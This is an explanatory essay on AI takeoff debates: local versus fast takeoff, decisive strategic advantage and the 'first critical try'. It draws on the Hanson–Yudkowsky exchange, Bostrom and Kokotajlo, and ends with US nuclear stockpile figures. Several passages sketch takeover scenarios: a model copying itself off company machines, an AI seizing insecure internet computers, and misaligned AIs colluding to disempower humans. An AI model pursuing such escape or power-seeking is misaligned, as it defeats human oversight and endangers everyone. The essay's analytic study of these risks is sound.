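# Local takeoff, fast takeoff, decisive strategic advantage and the first critical try: four separate claims about advanced AI

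## The four claims and agent foundations research

AI takeoff is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence rises from roughly human ability to far above it. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued about it since the 2000s, largely because they disagree about how dangerous it would be. The debate involves four claims. Local takeoff is the claim that one AI project, small on a world scale, will go from rough parity with the others to being more capable than all of them combined. Fast takeoff is the claim that AI will go from roughly human level to far more capable in a short time, whoever builds it. The third claim is that some actor will gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), meaning enough technological and other advantage to dominate the world. The fourth is that humanity faces a first critical try, meaning the first time people run AI in a position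 where misalignment, a mismatch between its aims and what they intended, would cause an irreversible catastrophe.

People tend to defend or attack these claims together. An older word, "foom", covers most of them. It describes one project's AI improving itself in an accelerating loop (an intelligence explosion) and quickly coming to dominate the world. Careful writers combine the claims too. Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) opens by contrasting "a breakthrough within a small group", which he calls fast takeoff, with a continuous and widely distributed acceleration. This contrast combines the question of who is ahead with the question of how quickly AI advances, though the answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other.

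### One story and four changes to it

A hypothetical company of three hundred people is one of twelve AI developers with about the same abilities. On Monday, its new model becomes as good as the company's engineers at improving AI software, and they have it start improving itself. By Thursday, it outperforms the other eleven developers' systems combined. It has copied itself to machines outside the company, and no government could stop it if it tried to take over the world. Nobody has run a system in that position before, and if the engineers got its aims wrong, nobody will have a chance to correct the mistake.

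All four claims hold in this story. Now suppose the same method leaks to the other eleven companies on the same Monday. The twelve systems improve side by side and none pulls ahead, so the takeoff is as fast as before but no longer local. Together the systems could still overpower humanity if they cooperated, so they have a decisive strategic advantage as a group, and humanity still gets only one first critical try.

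A single company could also pull ahead slowly. It could buy better chips every year, hire well and guard its methods until, after thirty years, its systems outperformed everyone else's combined. That takeoff would be local but not fast, and there would still be a first day on which those systems could take over.

In the story, capability also leads very easily to power. A critical try can occur without a DSA. Suppose that governments have cut their weapons and power grids off from outside networks, and that even a very capable model cannot beat their armies. The model has no DSA, but it might still be able to design a pathogen that kills most people. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that domination may be much harder than destruction.

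A scenario in which the other three claims hold but there is more than one chance has to be more contrived. Suppose the model can only produce weapon designs and battle plans, the engineers can check these completely before use, and the company's owners use them to conquer the world. The takeoff is local and fast, and people hold the decisive strategic advantage. If the model is misaligned, the engineers find the bad designs and discard them. The conquest is a disaster for everyone outside the company, but misaligned AI played no part in it. It is doubtful that anyone could check such work completely, but the scenario is logically consistent.

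### Measures of speed

The most literal measure of takeoff speed is clock time, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He measured the time from roughly human-level machine intelligence to strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. As Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 6* (2014) sets out, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff of three weeks falls between the fast and moderate categories. The categories reflect what people could do in response. Matthew Barnett's survey *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) reports Bostrom's view that decades would let governments react and let developers test stronger systems in steps. It also reports the objection that what matters is how much alignment work people can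 finish, which calendar time measures poorly.

Bostrom's reason for expecting a fast or moderate takeoff fits in one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If outside researchers apply constant effort and recalcitrance is also constant, intelligence rises linearly. Past a point that Bostrom calls crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself. Effort then grows with intelligence, and if the two grow in proportion while recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. It would grow even faster if recalcitrance fell.

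Grace did not think the argument held. She thought its most controversial assumption was that growth before crossover would already be explosive, or else that crossover lies close to human level. She used Google as an example of a feedback loop that is far from crossover. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, and Google makes search 10% faster, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as quickly.

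Another measure of takeoff speed is economic doubling time. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Barnett points out that the test allows a third possibility, that output never doubles within a year.

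A discontinuity is a jump in capability far above the earlier trend. Grace measures its size by how many years the same gain would have taken at the old rate. If a technology improves by one unit a year and then gains fifty units overnight, it has skipped about fifty years of progress. Barnett calls a takeoff continuous if it roughly follows what people would have expected from past progress.

The measures can give different results. Suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest of the economy grows at 3%. After two years world output is up by about 16%. In the third year it rises by 80%, and in the fourth more than fivefold. AI has followed its trend exactly, so there is no discontinuity. But no four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*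 makes the same point, that steady technical progress can barely show in output figures until AI is about to transform the economy.

Economic output has a worse defect as a warning sign, since a catastrophe could happen before the growth does. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) jokes that the framing works if someone can price whatever AIs build after wiping out humanity. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, avoids some of this problem by measuring capability. He defines takeoff as the period from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. A claim that takeoff will be fast is therefore unclear unless it specifies the measure.

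### Locality, advantage and the single chance

Local takeoff is a claim about relative growth, that one project comes to outperform everyone else combined. Having the best model in the world falls well short of that. As a guest contributor to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Takeoff could also be fast without being local. The economist Robin Hanson rejects foom because he expects no single project to outgrow the rest, but he also argues that AI could make the world economy double within months.

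Capability is also different from DSA. Grace imagines an AI program whose copies together far outproduce humanity. If thousands of companies and governments each control some of the copies, the program may not dominate anyone, because its copies never act as a unit. The capability needed for a DSA also changes over time. A weapon that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to conquer a small country today.

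The danger depends on who holds the advantage. A human group might hold it by using obedient AI. The danger then is tyranny, because the AI does what its owners want and everyone else is subject to their power. AI systems might also hold the advantage against humanity. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) uses DSA in this sense, to mean the ability of AIs to kill or disempower all humans if they try, whether they act alone, in concert or merely at about the same time. The two cases overlap when the owners' power depends on a system that could turn it against them. The system then has the advantage too, and its obedience means that a critical try went well.

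Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the one-chance claim its best-known wording in *AGI Ruin*, a June 2022 list of dangers. He wrote that people must get alignment right on the "'first critical try' at operating at a 'dangerous' level of ...", where an unaligned system would kill everyone and leave nobody to try again. That wording doesn't specify how many projects are involved or how many days takeoff lasts. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he complains that opponents keep hearing a different claim, "ASI would win instantaneously because FOOM" (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

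The claim also implies nothing about how likely failure is. Carlsmith observes that a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to poison, but nobody worries because poison is so improbable. The claim also doesn't rule out learning beforehand, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2022 and again in 2026. Most of the practical disagreement is about a separate question, how much people can learn from weaker systems.

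### How the claims bear on one another

Speed affects locality through the lag, the calendar time a follower needs to reach a capability the leader already has. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on whether one AI or several would end up in control, starts from the idea that a power-seeking AI will probably end up as the only one in control if it gains power quickly compared with the lag to the next AI. If capability doubles every *d* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable. With a six-month lag, that ratio is about 1.4 if capability doubles every year, 64 if it doubles every month, and about 67 million if it doubles every week.

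Local takeoff requires the leader to be more capable than all its rivals combined. If eleven rivals are each six months behind, the leader must be more than eleven times as capable as each of them, which requires a doubling time below about seven and a half weeks. This calculation assumes that capability can be added up across projects and that the lag stays at six months while everything else accelerates. But a rival who steals the leader's model can shorten the lag to an afternoon.

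So speed makes local takeoff more likely, and both make it more likely that a single AI gains DSA. Carlsmith likewise worries about an AI that gains relative power very fast and one that starts out far enough ahead. These are tendencies, and exceptions are possible in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that DSA does not need a fast takeoff. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki page that tabulates five positions, gives him a "yes" for DSA and a "no" for discontinuity, but adds that the combination looks unstable, since whoever held DSA could probably produce a discontinuity soon afterwards. The same table defines discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than everyone else combined. That definition describes a takeoff that is both sudden and local, which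 shows how easily the claims merge.

A first critical try follows logically from DSA. If AI systems ever gain DSA over humanity, there is a first moment when they have it, whether getting there took a weekend or a century. Slow progress doesn't remove that moment, but it can leave people better prepared for it. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives this as the main benefit of a slow takeoff, because developers who find faults in their safety methods have time to fix them before AI becomes much more powerful. If AI systems never gain DSA, alone or together, there is no first critical try of this kind, though there could still be one of the pathogen kind.

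### Alignment, misalignment and agent foundations

Alignment is the work of making AI systems choose as people intend. Engineers can keep a weak system safe by limiting what it can do. Once a system could take over if it tried, those limits no longer protect people, and safety depends on how the system chooses. Carlsmith describes the alignment problem roughly as ensuring that a system chooses as intended by the time it is able to take over.

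Misalignment is the failure to do so, and it varies in severity. A misaligned chatbot may flatter its users, and its developer can retrain it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes a graver worry: agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have reason to seek power over humans if their objectives were problematic, because power is useful for almost any objective. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) argues that, for early systems of roughly human generality, developers can build safeguards that catch a misaligned model and let them correct course, even if nobody can solve alignment. That works as long as a failure leaves someone able to correct it.

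Agent foundations is theoretical research into how an ideal or highly capable agent should reason, decide and accept correction. MIRI was the main institution working on it for about a decade from 2013. Work in the field is typically a mathematical paper about idealised agents, whereas most alignment research today consists of experiments on trained models. One problem in agent foundations is corrigibility, which is how to specify an agent that does not resist when people correct it or shut it down.

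People disagree about what the mathematics was for. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky denies that MIRI ever meant to prove an AI safe or to build one out of the equations in its papers, but he defers explaining what the work was meant to do. A commenter on the essay took his view to be that good theory would help a lot on the first critical try, while practice on weaker systems without theory would not help much. Another replied that the one-chance argument does not depend on any such view. If the first commenter's summary is right, the case for agent foundations depends mainly on the claim about the first critical try, and how far it also needed a local or a fast takeoff is an open question.

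Eight cases test the claims. For each, a reader can mark whether a claim holds, fails or depends on another.

| Case | Local takeoff | Fast takeoff (by which measure?) | DSA (people or AI systems?) | First critical try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008 | | | | |
| The Industrial Revolution and the American nuclear monopoly | | | | |
| The frontier AI companies since 2019 | | | | |
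| The AI 2027 scenario and automated AI research | | | | |
| The Sable scenario and the dispute over one chance | | | | |
| A world of many comparable AI systems | | | | |
| The agent foundations agenda of 2014 | | | | |
| Hanson's 2017 argument for waiting | | | | |

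## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008

The first long argument over these claims took place in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky answered each other's posts about foom for several weeks. They debated in person in 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. MIRI later collected the posts, a transcript of that debate and a new technical report in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

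Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It makes tools that help it make better tools, and it keeps the best improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this could work, and compared UberTool to a real team. In the 1960s the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart led a team that built computer tools to help it build better ones, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because Engelbart could improve his team's tools but not its members' brains.

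Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. This scenario requires a single system, a sudden change and power over everyone else, so anyone who doubts one of the three will give it a low probability. Hanson mainly doubted that it would be a single system.

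### Recursive self-improvement

Yudkowsky used three quantities to explain how quickly a mind improves something. Optimization slope is the number and quality of the improvements within reach. Optimization resources are the computing power, data and trials available to find them. Optimization efficiency is how well the mind uses those resources, which depends on its design and on what it knows. Designing a better bridge may add to what engineers know, but it doesn't change how their brains work.

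An AI could change that. Suppose it stores and retrieves memories with some algorithm, and its programmers ask it to design a better one. This is an ordinary programming task, but the AI can then install the new algorithm in itself and do every later task with a better memory, including improving itself again. Yudkowsky called this recursion. The term "recursive self-improvement" is now used more loosely, and Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it even where humans still do almost all the work.

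His simplest illustration was a bond. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows linearly, *y* = *mt*. If the owner reinvests it, the growth rate is proportional to what has already accumulated, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, so the total grows exponentially, *y* = e^(*mt*). At 10% a year, a $100 bond earns $500 over fifty years if the owner spends the interest and about $11,600 if the owner reinvests it.

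Yudkowsky didn't believe that such equations could predict a real AI's course. He drew only the qualitative conclusion that an AI working on itself should either stall or explode. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom caused an average of *k* others to split. When *k* reached 1.0006 in December 1942, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 the reaction would have died away. Similarly, if each improvement to an AI leads on average to *k* further improvements, the total, counting the first, is two when *k* is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. At 1 or above, improvements continue until something else stops them. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, is far below the threshold. If it works on its own code, it speeds itself up once and then stops.

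More hardware might push an AI over the threshold. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make its planned changes. It then takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if ten thousand times the computing power makes it only ten times as fast, the changes take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement runs on the larger hardware.

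Yudkowsky's evidence came mostly from evolution. Selection pressure on our ancestors' brains was roughly constant, and the brains improved at a steady or rising rate up to human level. He inferred that better minds do not become much harder to find, at least up to that point. This is some evidence for a fast takeoff, but we can infer little from it about minds above human level, and engineers may meet obstacles that evolution didn't.

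The claim that intelligence must "stall or explode" is too strong mathematically. If d*y*/d*t* = √*y*, for instance, intelligence grows with the square of time, which is neither a stall nor an explosion. Many forms of diminishing returns produce such intermediate growth, so a gradual takeoff does not need the one exact law that Yudkowsky suggested it would. His argument about pace was stronger. A two-gigahertz processor can do about 10^15 sequential operations in a week, so even intermediate growth might look sudden to people.

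In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the technical report in the 2013 book, Yudkowsky turned the argument into a research question about returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI uses the results of its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it think more or think better. The question is how much extra thinking each round produces. Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human evolution, computer hardware and chess programs, and proposed that people on each side write down their return curves so that others could check them against history. He expected better algorithms to matter most, followed by bigger or faster minds, then additional minds. The report treats local and distributed explosions as a separate topic.

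### Whether the gains stay in one project

Yudkowsky knew he needed a further argument for locality. Most critics objected to the "fast" part of his claim, he wrote, whereas Hanson objected to the "local" part. Yudkowsky argued that AIs would find it hard to trade knowledge and code improvements. In 2008 every group trying to build a general AI had its own design, and nobody could buy ready-made learned knowledge and add it to a new system. Even if two AIs ran the same code, he thought, each would form its own concepts about an apple, and neither could read the other's. He also expected that an AI could change its own program far more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with a different program, so each AI's gains would compound within that AI.

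Hanson replied that most technologies begin in a confusing variety of designs and then converge, because builders and buyers gain from common standards. He imagined many developers using similar designs, with systems that improve mainly by accumulating content (broadly, knowledge and skills). The AI sector as a whole might then grow very quickly, but he found it hard to imagine one project getting vastly ahead of the others. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* presents a mathematical model in which each project divides its effort between improving itself and trading with others. If a project would spend most of its effort on private improvements, the outcome starts to resemble Yudkowsky's scenario.

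By the end, both men thought that much depended on how much AI progress comes from architecture, meaning a mind's basic design, and how much from content. In the 2011 debate Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated existing AI from the kind he feared. Hanson had already considered twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness. Together they would multiply it about a millionfold, which he thought was nowhere near enough to overtake the world. He also doubted that such insights come so often. He pointed out that land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people have organized the city, yet nobody expects a theorist to discover a deep theory of cities, build a vastly better one and conquer the world with the profits. Cities improve as people get many details right, and he expected minds to improve the same way.

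Hanson imagined a group of humans with better brains, left in a forest and cut off from everyone else. He would bet on the rest of us over them, because we have civilization. Yudkowsky pointed to other animals, which had a head start of millions of years and still cannot compete with humans, because they lack our brain architecture. The examples are compatible, and neither settles whether civilization or architecture would matter more for AI.

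### Growth modes

Hanson expected fast progress, and he set out his forecast in 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. It divides human history into three growth modes, each with a fairly steady doubling time. The foraging population doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming began about 10,000 years ago, and the farming economy doubled about every 900 years. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up roughly 250-fold at the first transition and 60-fold at the second. His later post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, adds that each transition took less time than one doubling in the old mode.

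Hanson wrote that if the next transition followed the pattern, the world economy would soon double every week to every month. His own figures imply slower growth, since fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 is about three months. If the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of leaving its old trend, and in two more years it might grow a millionfold.

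Hanson thought the most likely cause was emulations, which are computer copies of scanned human brains. Companies could copy a trained worker much faster than people can raise and educate a child, and the cost of each copy would fall with the price of computing. This forecast doesn't require any machine to be smarter than a person or to redesign itself.

Two past transitions are weak evidence for a third, and some people read the same history as one long acceleration. Yudkowsky objected that it made no sense to predict the same one-month doubling time whether the next big invention was self-improving AI or a drug that adds five IQ points. Hanson answered that his estimate was unconditional and that he did not claim every invention would have the same effect.

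Hanson therefore expected a fast takeoff, by an economic measure, but rejected a local one. Readers have still merged the two questions. A post on Econlib (2013) sided with him and said that superintelligence would arrive "in a gradual and decentralized manner". Hanson did expect progress to be decentralized, but the millionfold increase in two years that he described would not be gradual.

Hanson did not think everyone would gain equally. In *Flexible Law Wins* he acknowledged that past transitions gave an advantage to the places that went through them first. But he thought trade, shared standards and information leaks had kept the winners of the farming and industrial transitions from getting too far ahead. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, asked about a secret government project with a six-month lead in emulations. Its leaders might use obedient copies to take permanent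 control of the world. People would then hold a decisive strategic advantage, perhaps without any local takeoff. Hanson replied that the methods of control Shulman had listed fell far short of what a totalitarian world regime would need.

### Hanson's definition of foom

In 2017, while arguing that most work on AI risk could wait, Hanson described foom as a series of steps, each of which involves a different claim. Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016) quotes an earlier version from one of Hanson's books.

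| Step in Hanson's description | Claim |
|---|---|
| A small team has one AI, and their resources are tiny on a world scale | Starting point of a local takeoff |
| The team finds a big innovation in the AI's architecture, and performance leaps | Discontinuity |
| With the improved AI, the team quickly finds several more innovations | Intelligence explosion |
| Everyone else, including other AI teams, improves much less | Local takeoff |
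| The AI outperforms the rest of the world combined in at least one key task, such as theft or innovation | Local takeoff, though perhaps in one task only |
| It gathers resources until it is more powerful than everyone else combined | DSA, which the AI holds |
| All this takes hours to months | Fast takeoff, by clock time |

Hanson rejected the fourth step. He wrote that a person could expect very smart machines, expect them soon, and expect a world full of them to grow very fast, and still not believe in foom. The argument without the fourth step is close to his own forecast.

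Yudkowsky usually spoke of a foom taking weeks or hours, but in 2008 he wrote that one taking two years would still support his core argument. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping such a project secure for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of. A slow foom therefore depends on secrecy, or on an AI strong enough to survive discovery, while a foom of one week may need neither.

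None of the steps includes misalignment or having only one chance to get it right. Hanson added separately that if law, competition and politics could not restrain such a system, safety would depend more on its initial design. This is the first-critical-try claim, and it follows from the step about decisive strategic advantage. Yudkowsky had put it more forcefully in 2008, writing that "a single misstep could be fatal" and that nobody could rely on correcting mistakes later.

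Yudkowsky did not think the danger required a local takeoff, either. Even if many AIs shared their improvements, he thought, people could not install those improvements in human brains, and the AIs as a group would leave humanity behind. AIs without humane values could then easily agree to cut humans out. Hanson replied that AIs would need law and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would threaten those institutions. Here the two disagreed about what AIs with a collective decisive strategic advantage would do with it, rather than about locality.

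### How the predictions turned out

No AI has taken over the world, so the central claim remains untested. But both men also made smaller predictions that people can check. One reader reviewed them in 2023 and concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, though the result could range from a tie to a large Hanson lead depending on how the predictions were weighted. Other readers disputed several of those assessments.

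Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, a project whose staff entered millions of common-sense facts into a database by hand. Hanson considered the project promising, while Yudkowsky thought the database contained almost no knowledge of the world. Modern AI was developed without it. Hanson also thought brain emulation would probably arrive before AI that people designed directly, but that now looks very unlikely.

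Hanson did much better on computing power. Yudkowsky suspected that a desktop computer of 2008, perhaps even one of 1996, could run a mind about as formidable as a human's. Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to use old methods more vigorously. A year later AlexNet, a neural network that recognized images, began the current era of AI, largely because running it on graphics chips let its designers make it much bigger. From 2012 to 2020 the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, and that algorithms have also improved rapidly. Nobody has shown that Yudkowsky's desktop mind is impossible. But a project that needs enormous amounts of hardware can hardly start out tiny on a world scale, and is difficult to hide.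 The expense also keeps most rivals out, which could still leave a few projects far ahead of everyone else.

The record on sharing is mixed because the two men were discussing both methods and learned content. Methods have spread, as Hanson expected. Developers converged on neural networks and then largely on one design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with text, images and speech. Learned content is harder to transfer. Engineers can connect a language model to an image model. They can also sometimes merge two models by averaging their internal numbers, but usually only if both started from the same partly trained network. If two companies train language models separately, neither can copy what the other's model has learned into its own. It can train its model on the other's output, but this is slower and loses some of the content. Yudkowsky was therefore partly right about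 sharing between AIs but mostly wrong about sharing across the field, because human researchers carried methods between projects.

Both sides have also claimed support from evidence about how much AI needs human knowledge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as support for the power of architecture. Hanson called it weak evidence, since he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. Language models are far more general and learn from a large share of everything people have written. Their reliance on human writing fits Hanson's emphasis on content, but their generality better fits the view of Yudkowsky, who had doubted that anyone could build an AI with humanlike skill at biology research without it also being able to learn many other jobs.

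Yudkowsky also listed the paths that his theory allowed. In one, programmers with only partial insight use huge amounts of hardware to push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, while the AI contributes little to its own design. He called this path unlikely and said that it would count against him to some degree if it happened. It fairly describes AI's progress through the early 2020s. He ruled out the possibility that programmers could then push the AI past the smartest humans and still see only smooth improvement, without an intelligence explosion.

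## The Industrial Revolution and the American nuclear monopoly

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly about whether one project could get far ahead. Later writers have used history to try to answer the separate question of how far ahead a project would have to be to dominate everyone else. Their most common examples are the Industrial Revolution, when a few countries pulled away from the rest of the world, and the four years after 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs.

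### Bostrom's argument

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the outcome depends largely on how long takeoff lasts compared with the lag between the leading project and the next. He estimated typical lags by looking at six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important.

| Technology | First country, by Bostrom's dates | Lag of the second |
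|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 months |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | United States | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | 60 months |

A takeoff of a few days is shorter than any of these lags, so the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else started. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. A takeoff of intermediate length could produce either outcome, since a small lag can still become a large gap in capability if progress speeds up towards the end.

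Bostrom also thought that AI might leak less than other technologies. Followers usually narrow the gap by copying the leader, but a project run by AI systems has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe or hire away. A leader that is far enough ahead may also use technology that its followers couldn't copy even if they saw it.

According to Grace's reading guide, Bostrom distinguished having a decisive strategic advantage from using it to form a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a tyranny or a democratic world government. He thought people had many reasons to hold back. A government will not usually risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold gain, conspirators fear one another, and conquest is expensive. He expected a superintelligent AI to have fewer of these inhibitions.

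Christiano replied in the same guide that technologies normally spread. A small group with a valuable invention tends to sell or lease it, because it is worth more when more people use it. Even in wartime, he argued, allies share technology until only a handful of factions are left. He added in the comments that a firm that became economically dominant through AI would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start stealing everyone else's. This is a good argument about companies but a much weaker one about a powerful state, because nobody can confiscate such a state's assets without a war.

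### Kokotajlo's thirty-year lead

Kokotajlo's 2019 post started from Christiano's own forecast that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast, with many projects trading and stealing one another's ideas. Kokotajlo argued that even in that world, there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would be able to take over.

He first asked how large a technological lead a country would have needed in the past to conquer the world. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A fighter plane could shoot down planes thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. He concluded from such cases that, on several occasions in the past three centuries, one country could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years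 earlier. Thirty years of progress would take three years at 10 times the historical pace, and less than four months at 100 times.

Kokotajlo used a toy model to explain how a project might get that far ahead. Each project discovers innovations at its own rate and chooses whether to publish or hoard them. It can use everything it has hoarded plus everything anyone has published. The leader therefore only needs a bigger private hoard than any other project, even if it innovates more slowly than the rest of the world combined. If innovations also speed up research, the hoard grows faster and faster.

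This plan fails if the secrets leak or the money runs out. Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks to become 10 to 100 times as frequent, because the spies and the institutions they spy on would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the bomb, and still took four more years to build its own. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but Kokotajlo thought secrets leaked much more easily from an entire economy than from one AI project. As for money, the AI company DeepMind was then losing something like a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it.

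In his illustrative scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, and the lead shrinks to six months partway through takeoff. He compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but that figure looks wrong, because by his own conversion they equal 5 to 50 years. They reach the thirty-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

Christiano objected that a company that hoards its technology will fall behind one that sells it and uses the money to develop more. If AI were already making the economy boom, an investor rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be relatively poor a few years later. Another commenter countered that a company can sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could also tax the booming economy and spend the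 money on a secret project.

Other commenters attacked the thirty-year figure. One argued that the German army of 1939 would have run out of fuel in 1910, because European industry of the time could not have supplied it. Another pointed out that the figure comes from countries that already made up a sizeable part of the world. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, and it would have to double about 17 times to match the rest. Kokotajlo answered with the example of Hernán Cortés. He roughly estimated that Cortés arrived in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income and population, and Cortés ruled it three years later. But Grace's readers had already argued over Cortés in 2014, and some noted that smallpox-like epidemics and large numbers of local rebels had helped him. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find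 human allies too.

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He thought this mistake was fatal, and none of these commenters had found it.

Suppose that every project gains ten ideas a year and the leader is one year ahead, so it has ten ideas that nobody else has. At this pace, a thirty-year lead would be 300 ideas. Now suppose that progress becomes ten times as fast. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the follower stays a year behind, and the leader's advantage grows to about 100 ideas. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as the distance between them grows. If nearly all the new ideas are public instead, everyone gains 100 ideas a year, the leader still has only slightly more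 than ten of its own, and a follower can catch up in about five weeks.

Faster progress therefore reduces both the lead a project needs and the lead it has. Kokotajlo told a commenter that his corrected argument pointed to nearly the opposite conclusion, because DSA becomes less likely the more widely progress is distributed. He still thought DSA was possible if takeoff were uneven, and that it would probably be enough for one corporation to do about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. That share is less than local takeoff requires, but it is a large step towards it. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about companies.

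### The American monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. For the 49 months in between, the United States alone had the most destructive weapon ever made, but it did not take over the world.

The United States had very few bombs during its nuclear monopoly. The U.S. Department of Energy (1993) declassified the annual stockpile totals, and its *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) still refers readers to that release for the years before 1962. Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, in a standard collection of historical statistics, gives higher estimates. Soviet totals appear in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table published by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP.

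| Year | American bombs (Department of Energy) | American bombs (Gartner) | Soviet bombs (CNDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |

According to official figures, the United States had no more than 13 bombs for over half of its nuclear monopoly. In April 1947 it probably had the parts for about seven, and none was fully assembled.

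Military planners wanted far more bombs than the United States had. Business Insider's *The Pentagon Estimated That 204 Atomic Bombs Could Destroy The Soviet Union* describes an estimate from 1945. It quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who thinks the planners' real requirement was higher than 204. The planners assumed that only 48% of the bombs would be effective, because some bombers would crash, get shot down or miss, and some bombs would be duds. They therefore allotted about six bombs to each city instead of three. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought their total was excessive, but even a much lower one would have exceeded the stockpile for years.

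Delivery was difficult too. The first delivery system was a B-29 bomber carrying a single bomb (Norris, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, 2013). Soviet air defences would have had a chance to stop each bomber.

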